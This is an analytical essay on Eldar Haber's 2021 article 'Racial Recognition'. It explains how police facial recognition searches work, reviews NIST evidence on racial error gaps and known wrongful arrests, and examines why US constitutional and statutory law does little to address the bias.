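# Eldar Haber's "Racial Recognition" and the regulation of police facial recognition

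## The article and the police face search it examines

Eldar Haber's *Racial Recognition* (2021) is a law review article on how the United States should regulate police use of facial recognition. Police mostly use the technology to identify people. Software compares a picture of someone who may have committed a crime with a large database of photos of named people. Haber argues that racial bias enters these searches through the software, the stored photos and the officers who use both, and that American law does little about it. He calls police use of recognition technology "racial recognition" when the algorithms, data or human decisions are racially biased. He wants Congress to ban police use of facial recognition, study it, and then allow it again under strict rules.

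Haber is an associate professor of law at the University of Haifa in Israel and co-directs its Center for Law & Technology. *Racial Recognition* came out in the Cardozo Law Review, an American journal, on 27 December 2021 (volume 43, starting at page 71). His university profile lists a 2023 article in Hebrew on facial recognition in predictive policing and a €2 million European research grant, won in 2025, to study generative AI in criminal justice.

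The article followed the nationwide protests against police racism that the killing of George Floyd set off in 2020. Haber reports that police in Miami and New York used facial recognition to track down Black Lives Matter activists, and that police in Baltimore reportedly linked images of protesters to their social media profiles. In June 2020, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and within days Amazon and Microsoft suspended police use of their products.

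The first known case of a wrongful arrest after a face search became public the same month. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he did not commit and held him for nearly 30 hours. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, publicized his case in June (ACLU, 2020). On 10 July the Detroit Free Press reported that a false match had also led to the arrest of Michael Oliver, a 25-year-old Black man from the same city, and the ACLU called his the second known case in a statement that day. Haber dates the first Detroit arrest to June 2020, but that is when the public learned of it. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by the ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler, dates Williams's arrest to January 2020 and Oliver's to July 2019. It also lists an earlier arrest, that of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey in February 2019. Only a few cases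 were public when Haber wrote, but by June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15.

By then, some cities had banned government use of facial recognition, and others had banned only its use in officers' body cameras. A few states had passed limits, and New Jersey had barred its police from using one company, Clearview AI. Congress had passed no law on facial recognition. Yu and Wessler count more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions that now ban police use altogether.

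### How a face search works

A search starts with a probe image, the photo of the unknown suspect. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that British police take these images from sources such as security cameras, mobile phones and social media. Software finds the face in the photo, and a neural network converts it into a list of numbers called a template. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, developers train the network by showing it pairs of photos and adjusting it so that two photos of the same person score as more similar and photos of two different people as less similar. After enough adjustments, the network also works on faces that were not in the training data.

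The software then compares the probe's template with the template of every photo in the gallery, the store of photos it searches, and produces a similarity score for each comparison. The score measures likeness on the product's own scale, but it is easily mistaken for the probability that the two photos show the same person. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reported that the system in a 2024 Florida case had returned a "93 percent match" to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles from the scene. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

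The results an officer sees depend on how many candidates the software may return and on the threshold, which is the score a photo must reach to appear at all. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from NIST, the US standards agency that tests these products, gives an example in which a search produces eight candidates, with scores of 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and lower, down to 0.016. With no threshold and a list of eight, a human examiner looks at all of them. Setting the threshold at 3.0 leaves only the top candidate and removes the second, although its score is nearly the same.

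In criminal investigations, police often work from a list of possible matches. The FBI's mugshot service returned between 2 and 50 candidates to state and local police, according to GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016), an audit for the US Congress. A search that returns a fixed number of candidates, with no minimum similarity score, fills the list even when the suspect's photo is not in the database, in which case every candidate is the wrong person.

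Someone then has to examine the candidates. In Britain, a trained user and an investigating officer must both assess every potential match by eye, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*. At the FBI's face unit, a specialist reviews the results and passes on the top one or two, according to *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a report on American police face databases.

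A candidate who remains after the review is supposed to be treated only as a lead. The Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security advise American police, in their best practices, not to use a result as the sole basis for identification or for probable cause, the level of evidence that the Constitution requires for an arrest or a warrant. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* likewise allows results to be shared only as investigative leads. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

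The problem is that police accept weak corroboration of a match. Dillon is now suing, and ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gives his side. A sheriff's office employee ran grainy surveillance photos through the software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked his photo out of a lineup, and police got a warrant on that basis. But the software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the surveillance photos. A witness choosing between a lookalike and random fillers will tend to pick the lookalike, guilty or not, so the lineup added much less than it seemed to. Yu and Wessler trace at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups tainted in this way. The evidence that didn't depend on Dillon's looks suggested he was the wrong man. One employee had called the suspect a regular, but Dillon lived five hours away, and licence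 plate readers had no record of his car near the restaurant around that date.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a reported match between photos of two different people. A false negative occurs when the suspect's photo is in the gallery but the search fails to return it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but, past some point, produces more false negatives.

A British police test shows the trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 photos and 3,914 searches for people who were not.

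| Threshold | Searches for absent people that return someone anyway | Searches for people in the gallery that miss them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,860 | 10% | 0% |
| 2,010 | 5% | 0% |
| 2,343 | 1% | 0% |
| 3,052 to 3,981 | 0% | 0% |
| 6,040 | 0% | 1% |
| 7,727 | 0% | 5% |
| 8,640 | 0% | 10% |

A middle range of thresholds produced no errors, which is impressive, but the test conditions were favorable. The subjects were extras and police cadets who had agreed to pose, and their photos were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A surveillance still can be far worse. Poor images lower the scores of true matches and can raise those of false ones. Grother shows a face of only 32 by 24 pixels scoring high against a photo of a different person. Once the two ranges of scores overlap, every threshold produces some errors, and whoever sets it has to decide which kind to allow more often.

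A miss loses police a lead, while a false positive can turn an innocent person in the gallery into a suspect, so police have an obvious reason to mind misses more. British forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

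A face search is harder than verification, the one-to-one check that a phone makes before it unlocks or a border gate makes against a passport. In verification, the person cooperates, the camera is close, and the software makes one comparison, whereas a face search makes one for every photo in the gallery. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *f* and the gallery holds *N* photos, the search will return *N* × *f* false matches on average. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, at a threshold allowing one false match in a million comparisons, the best algorithm of March 2026 missed only one genuine pair of mugshots in 500. That is excellent for unlocking a phone, but in a gallery of 30 million photos the same threshold would produce about 30 false matches per search. (This estimate assumes that all pairs of strangers look equally alike, which they don't.) A police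 search therefore needs a much stricter threshold or a person to sort through the results, and the accuracy of phone unlocking is a poor guide to how accurate the search will be.

### The galleries

The FBI's mugshot gallery held about 30 million photos in 2016, according to GAO. State and local police are its main users. The British equivalent has more than 19 million custody photos. Haber emphasizes that mugshot galleries reproduce any racial pattern in the arrests that supply their photos.

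Searching driver's licence photos extends police face searches to people who have never been arrested. The FBI's face unit, which runs searches for the bureau's own investigators, can send a probe image to other federal and state systems as well as to the mugshots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The states that had opened their licence photos to the unit had 64 million licensed drivers in 2014, according to The Perpetual Line-Up. Security Magazine's *FBI Using More Facial Recognition Technology to Fight Crime* reports a later GAO figure of more than 641 million photos available to the unit, including those in 21 state databases, though one person can have many photos.

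Clearview AI built its gallery by scraping pictures from sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Venmo, so it can include people with no arrest record or driver's licence. The company sells searches to police, who send in a probe image and get back possible matches. In 2021, Haber wrote that Clearview had billions of images and thousands of American police agencies as customers. Clearview now claims more than 70 billion images. Some companies also train their software on scraped photos, but the Federation of American Scientists thinks the cost makes it unlikely that Clearview trains on all of its images, and more likely that it uses them as the gallery.

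Sometimes the police do not know which gallery a name came from. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, was wanted for bank fraud in Maryland. A bank investigator had sent a security camera image to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list had run a face search and sent back her name. Yu and Wessler, whose organization represents Williams, write that the investigator told one police force only that facial recognition software had identified her, and told two others even less. The detectives compared the photos and thought Williams looked like the woman in the image. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

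### Scope and argument

Haber focuses on identifying suspects after a crime. He writes mainly about faces, but he wants the rules to cover voices and gestures too, because police could soon search by those instead. He would prohibit live facial recognition outright, even if it worked equally well for every race. This technology scans the faces of people passing a camera in real time. He hesitates only over emergencies, such as a terrorist attack in progress. Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition as of March 2026, according to POST.

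Haber divides the history of American policing into a political era (1840 to 1920), a professional era (1920 to 1970), a community policing era from the 1970s and a digital era from the early 1990s, possibly followed by an era of autonomous policing. Police adopted new tools in each era, from the multi-shot pistol to the fingerprint reader, and he expects them to adopt face searches too.

Haber's argument runs as follows:

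1. Face searches misidentify Black people more often than white people.
2. Policing adds to that bias, for instance through where cameras stand and whom officers decide to search for, so better accuracy alone is no cure.
3. Existing law, constitutional or statutory, does not correct the problem.
4. Police adoption of the technology is close to inevitable.
5. Therefore Congress should ban it now, study it, and then permit it for identifying suspects under federal rules.

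Haber's argument depends on some of these claims more than others. If newer software closed the racial gap in errors, the bias in policing would remain, and he would still have a case for regulation, though a weaker one for stopping every search in the meantime. His claim that police face searches are inevitable is hard to reconcile with his plan. It is his main reason for not asking for a permanent ban, since if police will end up with face searches anyway, Congress should set the terms first. But his plan begins by halting the searches, even though he writes that a technology already in use is very hard to stop.

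## What racial recognition means and how far the evidence supports it

Haber defines racial recognition in two different ways. In his introduction, he defines it as police use of recognition technology tainted by racist algorithms, datasets and decisions. This definition does not require intent to harm, so an unprejudiced officer using a biased product would be engaged in racial recognition. Later he writes that the term covers officers' use of "race, ethnicity, or national origin as a factor" in any police practice involving the technology.

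If software produces more false positives for Black faces but the officer ignores race, only the definition in the introduction applies. If a witness describes a white thief and an officer removes the Black candidates from the list, race is a factor in the search, though few people would call that racist. Most of Haber's argument depends on the definition in the introduction, since he blames the software and the stored photos as well as the officers.

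Racial recognition in that sense is broader than unequal error rates, which are a property of the software. It is also broader than racial profiling, in which officers treat race as a reason for suspicion, with or without software. Software can produce racially skewed results even when no officer is profiling anyone.

An algorithm that never makes a mistake is a hard case if police use it almost only on Black suspects. No false match would lead to an arrest, but Black offenders would be caught more often than white offenders who had committed the same crimes. Haber's concept covers this case if biased decisions led police to use the algorithm that way. He writes that people can still be biased after the bias in an algorithm is removed.

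Haber's nearest real example is Detroit, where the police department's weekly report showed that 97% of its face search requests concerned Black people. That figure alone does not prove bias, because Detroit is a majority-Black city and police can only search when they have a picture. It would be more useful to compare the figure with the share of Black suspects in all the cases where police had a usable photo. A difference would mean the officers' choices needed explaining, but even if the shares matched, there could still be bias in where the cameras are placed and which crimes police pursue.

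### Where bias can enter

Haber traces the bias to developers, training data, galleries, the placement of cameras and patrols, and individual officers. He argues that developers are mostly white men, that people recognize faces of their own race more easily, and that this difficulty with other faces carries over into the code. Some evidence suggests that the place of development matters. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study for NIST, found that several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, unlike most algorithms from elsewhere. But a neural network learns from photos how to compare faces, so the more likely cause is that Chinese companies train on more East Asian faces, though the study did not test this.

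The evidence that training data contributes to unequal errors is stronger. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a network whose training photos include only one Black person. It would learn to associate dark skin with that person, not the features that distinguish Black people from one another. Microsoft greatly improved its gender classifier's results for Black women by balancing the training data. But equal numbers are not enough. In one dataset with equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger. Some experiments with balanced data still produced unequal errors, and less balanced data sometimes gave more equal results.

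Haber also blames false positives on the poorer quality of Black people's photos, but poor quality better explains false negatives. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, bad lighting can make software miss a true match, whereas false positives occur mainly because two people's faces are similar, even in excellent photos. Blur can also cause a false positive when a gallery photo and a photo of someone else are both blurred, but better cameras would not close the racial gap in false positives.

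The other three sources lie in policing. Black people are overrepresented in mugshot galleries, so a search has more chances to pick the wrong Black person. Haber thinks this may be less of a problem with galleries taken from the internet, because Black people are less represented online. Camera placement and the patrol routes of officers wearing cameras affect whose faces become probe images. Finally, officers decide whom to search for and how to interpret the candidates the search returns. For these last two sources, Haber relies mostly on evidence of racial disparities in policing generally, which makes bias in face searches plausible but does not measure it.

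### Evidence on the software

Some of Haber's evidence comes from products that did not have to identify anyone. He cites Hewlett-Packard webcams that failed to track Black faces, Google software that labelled two Black men as gorillas, and a Twitter tool that favored lighter-skinned people when cropping pictures. Their failures therefore don't show how often a face search returns the wrong person. Grother and colleagues had already complained that critics of face recognition kept citing studies of software that guesses a person's gender.

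Haber's account of the ACLU's test of Amazon's Rekognition is more relevant. The ACLU compared photos of members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and the software falsely matched 28 members. The Federation of American Scientists notes that people of color were heavily overrepresented among them. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, which it said suited tasks such as finding celebrities on social media, while its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. It added that the racial skew might have come from the mugshots, if people of color were overrepresented in them. The ACLU replied that the product was dangerous because it was so inaccurate at its default setting and came with so little guidance for users.

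Amazon is right that the test can't show how Rekognition performs at a 99% confidence threshold, but police could also have used the default threshold. The objection about the mugshots offers little reassurance about police searches, since police galleries are full of mugshots. The test also shows how small error rates add up. The software made about 13 million comparisons for the 535 members, and its 28 false matches come to roughly two per million, yet about 5% of the members were matched to a stranger's mugshot.

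NIST's 2019 study is much better evidence. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, taken from American mugshots, immigration applications, visa files and border crossings. In verification, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although among American mugshots they were highest for American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. False negatives varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three, and in the mugshots Black people had the fewest.

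The study tested face searches separately, using mugshots of people aged 20 to 40 in galleries balanced by race or sex. Searches for Black men missed fewer true matches than searches for white men. With many algorithms, false positives were about ten times as common for Black women as for Black men. NIST's summary reports elevated false positives in searches only for Black women. The study therefore supports Haber's claim about face searches less firmly for Black men, the group wrongly arrested in most of the best-known cases, than for Black women.

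Several search algorithms, including ones from Idemia, NEC and Toshiba, showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and NIST notes that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. This is the industry's best evidence that the racial gap is a defect of particular products, which police could avoid by buying better ones. But the test used balanced galleries, which remove the effect of having more Black people among the photos searched. A product can therefore do well in the test and still produce more false matches for Black suspects when police use it.

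More recent figures still show a large gap in verification. Using NIST results from March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists calculates that the ten best algorithms produced, on average, about 23 times as many false positives for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and the best single algorithm about 17 times as many. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the federation that the racial gap his company finds in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. He has an interest in reporting a small gap, and the federation cites only a personal communication, but his figure may reflect conditions that NIST does not test.

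NIST's figures have several limits:

- They come from verification with good, passport-style photos, and not from searches with surveillance stills.
- Country of birth stands in for race, and a West African visa applicant is not a perfect proxy for a Black American.
- Cameras, lighting and labelling errors can differ between countries, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with faces.
- An average over ten algorithms describes none of them. In 2019, Grother and colleagues refused to average across algorithms, comparing it to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

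How much a ratio of 23 matters depends on how common the errors are. If an algorithm's error rates are 4% for one group and 2% for another, halving both shrinks the gap from two percentage points to one, but the first group's rate is still twice the second's. A large ratio may affect hardly anyone when errors are extremely rare, as in unlocking a phone, but it can mean many more wrong candidates in a police search, where errors are more common.

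Absolute gaps have shrunk as the software has improved, but relative gaps have not always done so. The federation found that some companies reduced their relative gaps within two or three years, while others made no progress or got worse. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* nevertheless describes the differences among top-ranked algorithms as very low. That could be true of absolute gaps, or of certain search algorithms, but it is hard to reconcile with an average 23-fold gap in verification.

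### Why equal error rates are not enough

An example with invented numbers shows how the gallery adds to the software's bias. Suppose a gallery holds 75,000 Black faces and 25,000 white faces, and the software returns only candidates above a threshold. At that threshold, it falsely matches Black strangers five times per million comparisons and white strangers once per million. Suppose also that false matches occur only between people of the same race. This last assumption is a simplification, but it has some support. Grother and colleagues cite a government study in which pairing strangers by age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false positives as pairing them at random.

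A search for a Black suspect who is not in the gallery will then return 0.375 false matches on average (75,000 × 5 ÷ 1,000,000). The same search for a white suspect will return 0.025 on average (25,000 × 1 ÷ 1,000,000).

| False match rates per million comparisons | Expected false matches, Black suspect | Expected false matches, white suspect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for Black faces, 1 for white faces | 0.375 | 0.025 | 15-fold |
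| 1 for both | 0.075 | 0.025 | threefold |

Equalizing the error rates removes most of the gap, but searches for Black suspects still produce three times as many false matches, because the gallery holds three times as many Black faces. With Klare's ratio of 1.5 the gap would be 4.5-fold, and with the federation's 23 it would be 69-fold. (NIST warns that some search algorithms don't simply compare the probe with each photo in turn, so this arithmetic will not fit them.)

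The gap widens further when police search mostly for Black suspects. If 97 of every 100 searches were for Black suspects, as in Detroit's report, equal error rates would still produce about 7.3 false matches to Black people and fewer than 0.1 to white people. This supports Haber's view that accurate software would not fully solve the problem. In this example, though, better software would eliminate four-fifths of the false matches to Black people.

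The calculation changes if the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, because the list is then equally long whatever the suspect's race. Grother and colleagues call differences in the software's false positive rates "immaterial" in this case, because the result depends on the person reviewing the list. They note, however, that if the screen displays scores, reviewers will see higher ones for Black women and may be influenced by them. For police who use such lists, the 23-fold gap is a poor guide to how many innocent people will come under suspicion.

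### Wrongful arrests

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how little police may check a false match before acting on it. Police had a poor surveillance video of a theft in which a shadow obscured the thief's face, and a face search returned Williams. With no eyewitness available, they showed the video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who picked Williams out of a set of photos. As with the lineup in Robert Dillon's case, this identification added little to the evidence from the match. According to the Federation of American Scientists, police never investigated Williams's alibi, and they arrested him more than a year after the theft. Detroit's police chief at the time called this "sloppy, sloppy investigative work." One case can't show that the software would have done better with a white suspect.

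Counts of such arrests vary. The federation knew of at least nine in March 2026, Yu and Wessler list 14 people, and ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest due to false facial recognition* gives 15. All the arrests on Yu and Wessler's list took place by August 2025, so new arrests don't explain why their count is higher than the federation's. Some cases became public only years later, and writers may disagree about which to include. Yu and Wessler include Jason Killinger, although the match that led to his arrest in Reno came from a casino's system, according to Burt (2026) in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*. They don't list Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 over a check fraud in Kentucky. ID Tech reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank.

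The true number is probably higher. Police did not always tell defendants about a face search, so some never learned that one had played a part in their arrest, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of a Washington Post investigation. The counts also can't be used to calculate an error rate. New York police alone made 2,878 arrests after face searches in the first five years they used the technology, and it is not known how many were mistakes.

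Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested are Black, as one would expect if Haber is right. But biased software, a disproportionately Black gallery and a habit of searching mainly for Black suspects could each produce the same pattern. Some recent cases involve white people, including Robert Dillon and a Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Biometric Update suggests that more such cases could weaken the claim that the technology is biased. They would weaken it only if they changed the rates for each race, since software can be biased against Black people and still misidentify white people.

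### Arrest rates

Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, looked for a broader effect by comparing 1,136 American cities with and without police facial recognition in 2016. Use of the technology was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people, and so with a wider racial gap. The effect was larger for adults.

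The researchers conclude that facial recognition contributes to the gap, but this is hard to establish from one year of data. Police departments choose whether to adopt the technology, and those that do may already differ in ways that affect arrests. The study used a "doubly robust" method, which models both which departments adopt the technology and what their arrest rates would otherwise be. The estimate can be right even if one model is wrong, but not if the researchers failed to measure something important that affects both adoption and arrests.

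The size of the effect is also puzzling. New York's 2,878 arrests over five years average fewer than 600 a year, in the country's largest police force. Direct identifications on that scale seem too few to shift a city's overall arrest rates much, and it is unclear why they would lower the rate for white people. Departments that bought facial recognition may also have policed differently in other ways.

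*Police Facial Recognition Technology Can't Tell Black People Apart*, published in Scientific American, attributes the racial disparity in arrests to unrepresentative training data, a belief that the software is infallible, and officers' own biases. The article presents these explanations as opinion, and city arrest totals can't distinguish between them. The underlying study is a reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence that face searches caused the disparity.

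### Whether human review catches the errors

If officers reliably rejected false matches, biased software would do much less harm. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a commentator who thinks a simple rule requiring additional confirmation "would probably do the trick." Extra evidence can help, but having a person compare the same faces again may not. Software tends to fail on pairs of faces that people also find difficult, and people are worse at recognizing faces of other races. Some research suggests that combining the software's result with a less accurate human judgment can lower accuracy.

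Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, makes the problem worse. Haber points out that it can affect officers with no racial prejudice, who may then act on the software's racial errors. The Scientific American article warns that officers who hold stereotypes may accept a result more readily when it fits what they already believe.

In several known cases, police had evidence that should have made them doubt the match. Yu and Wessler report that Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms and the suspect did not. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, unlike the woman in the carjacking footage. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

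These cases can't show how often review works, because when an officer correctly rejects a false match, there is no wrongful arrest to count. But they show that a written policy is not enough. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes the Jacksonville arrests to police treating candidates as probable cause rather than leads. New York has a specialist unit to review matches and a rule that a match is only a lead, but its police still arrested Trevis Williams after the victim identified him in a photo lineup. She had originally described a man eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter.

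## Why Haber finds existing law insufficient

People wrongly arrested after a police face search can sue, but Haber thinks existing law does little about the racial bias behind such arrests. He examines the First, Fourth, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments and several statutes. In his view, most plaintiffs would fail because the search was legal or they could not prove anyone meant to discriminate.

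### The First Amendment

The First Amendment protects speech and association, including some anonymous speech. People may stay away from a protest if police can identify them from a photo, and Haber accepts that this could raise a First Amendment concern. But he doubts that identifying someone is enough to violate the amendment, and notes that even surveillance of speech may not violate it.

Probable cause usually defeats a protester's claim that police arrested her because of her views, whatever the officer's motive. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court left a narrow exception for people who can show that police don't normally arrest others for the same conduct, such as jaywalking. If facial recognition software correctly identifies a protester as the person smashing a window in a video, she has almost no claim, even if police ran the search only because of the sign she was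 carrying.

### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but a face search may not be a "search" in the constitutional sense. Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that the person actually held and that society regards as reasonable. Police generally need a warrant for such a search. Haber applies the *Katz* test to each part of a face search.

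Haber starts with the probe image. People in a public place show their faces to everyone around them, and police, like anyone else, may generally photograph them. Haber therefore sees little expectation of privacy there, unless someone tries to hide their face. He leaves open that this could change as cameras spread, and quotes Chief Justice Roberts's remark in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that people keep some Fourth Amendment protection in public. *Carpenter* held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of a phone's location records. A single face search reveals much less than those records, but police could use a network of cameras that recognized faces to reconstruct someone's movements, as they can with phone records.

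Courts are now divided over a similar technology, Flock's licence plate cameras. In September 2026, Reason's *No warrant, no suspicion, no problem* (2026) reported that courts were exempting Flock searches from Fourth Amendment rules. About two weeks later, Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reported that a federal judge had ruled the other way and called the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance." If higher courts agree with that judge, the ruling will mainly help people challenging live facial recognition or tracking across many cameras. It would do less for a suspect whose face police took from one shop's video.

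Haber next asks whether police need a warrant to search the gallery. He thinks they probably don't if they hold the photos lawfully, as with mugshots, or if they collected them from public web pages. The same goes for driver's licence photos unless state law forbids it. For photos held by companies, he relies on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily share with someone else.

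The third-party doctrine fits Clearview poorly. People gave their photos to Facebook or Venmo under terms that probably prohibited scraping, a problem that Haber notices but leaves to contract law. Some people shared nothing and are in Clearview's gallery only because a friend posted their picture. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court also refused to apply the doctrine to phone location records, partly because people don't really choose to share them. Still, the government could reply that anyone could see a photo on a public page.

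The last part is the algorithm. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police had searched a house when they measured its heat from the street with a thermal imager, a device the public did not generally use. Haber thinks a similar argument might work against recognition software that only police have. But a website called PimEyes lets anyone upload a photo and search for the same face online, which makes it hard to argue that people wouldn't expect police to do the same. *Kyllo* also concerned the inside of a home, which courts protect much more strongly than a face in public.

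The Fourth Amendment also does little about racial motives. Haber points out that courts have treated an officer's racial bias as irrelevant to whether a search was reasonable if the search was otherwise lawful. Courts also excuse isolated, honest mistakes by police, though not systemic ones. A department might be making a systemic mistake if it kept using software that it knew made far more errors for some racial groups than for others, but a plaintiff would still need a search or an arrest to challenge.

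### Equal protection

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states, and therefore local police, to give everyone the equal protection of the laws. Courts apply the same rule to federal agencies through the Fifth Amendment. Someone who claims that a police practice is racially discriminatory must prove both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose.

Haber thinks error rates could help prove discriminatory effect, but this is probably harder than he suggests, because NIST's tests don't show how a product performs with a particular department's gallery and threshold. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court required defendants who alleged racially selective prosecution to produce evidence that prosecutors had spared similar suspects of other races. Detroit's report that 97% of its requests concerned Black people lacks that kind of comparison, because it gives no information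 about white suspects for whom police could have searched but didn't.

Proving purpose is harder still. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court held that officials must have acted because of the harm to a group, not merely despite knowing about it. An officer who uses software to catch a thief, knowing that it makes more mistakes with Black faces, does not have a discriminatory purpose under that standard. Statistics are rarely enough to prove purpose. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia, relied on a study showing that killers of white people were far more likely to receive the death penalty. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court assumed the study was valid but ruled against him because it did not prove that anyone in his case had discriminated.

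Haber concludes that plaintiffs would have to focus on the human decisions about whom to search for and how to interpret the results. A racist officer will give a reason other than race for both. An officer with unconscious bias may not know that he has discriminated, and one who trusts the computer too much may have no racial motive.

Even the open use of race may be lawful. In *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000), police in a small New York town had questioned Black residents because a victim described her attacker as Black. A federal appeals court found no equal protection violation because the police were acting on a description. Haber's broader definition of racial recognition covers any use of race as a factor, so it includes conduct that courts have allowed.

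### Qualified immunity

A plaintiff who proves a constitutional violation can still be denied damages. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying them unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. In practice, earlier rulings must have made it clear to any reasonable officer that the conduct was illegal. Haber thinks this makes damages hard to win, especially when the violation results from human error.

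The novelty of facial recognition makes qualified immunity harder to overcome if a court requires an earlier case about the technology, since there are so few. Novelty matters much less if the court asks only whether officers already knew that an arrest requires probable cause. Cities don't have qualified immunity, but a plaintiff who sues one must show that its policy or custom caused the violation, and a single officer's mistake is usually not enough.

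### Federal and state statutes

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, including many police departments. If it covered disparate impact, meaning harm that falls more heavily on one group whether or not anyone intended it, plaintiffs could use it without proving a discriminatory purpose. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI over disparate impact. Federal agencies could still act on it through their own regulations until the Department of Justice repealed its disparate impact rules in December 2025. The repeal came after Haber wrote and strengthens his argument that Title VI is insufficient.

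Haber reads another law, the Safe Streets Act, as forbidding police practices with a racially disparate impact. This is close to what his argument needs, since a plaintiff could rely on unequal results without proving that an officer intended to discriminate. But he says that antidiscrimination laws have rarely changed police practices systematically, and that courts don't yet treat disparate impact as part of criminal enforcement. These laws also don't regulate the algorithm or its training data.

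Privacy statutes have different gaps. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies handle personal records, but it does not bind the state and local police who run most searches of the FBI's mugshots. The FBI has also exempted its biometric database from parts of the act. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to assess the privacy risks of their systems, but Haber complains that agencies are slow to update these assessments. GAO's 2016 audit found that the FBI's face unit had started running searches before the bureau published an assessment. An assessment can inform the public, but it does not give a person whom police wrongly arrest grounds to sue.

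Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is much stricter, but it applies to companies, not police. A company must get written consent before it collects someone's biometric data, and it may not profit from the data. A state can still use such a law to restrict police searches indirectly, by regulating the company that provides them. In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit under the act by agreeing, among other things, not to sell its database to Illinois police for five years. The settlement did not restrict mugshot searches, and it applied equally to people of every race.

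### The ruling in *Osorio v. Kilmer*

Haber's Fourth Amendment analysis centers on whether police may run a face search, while a federal lawsuit in Kentucky concerns what they may do with the result. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to ID Tech, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case on 6 November 2026, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." An arrest is a seizure, so it needs probable cause even if the search that led to it needed no justification.

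Kilmer had a warrant, which would normally protect him. Someone who challenges an arrest under a warrant must generally show that the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the judge, and that an honest account would not have established probable cause. Meredith found "good reason" to think that the issuing judge would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

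Kilmer also argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law, but Meredith denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. Osorio says the Florence police's policy treated face matches only as leads. KLC (2025), a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities, contains a similar rule. Breaking department policy is not automatically unconstitutional, but it makes it harder for an officer to say he had no reason to know better.

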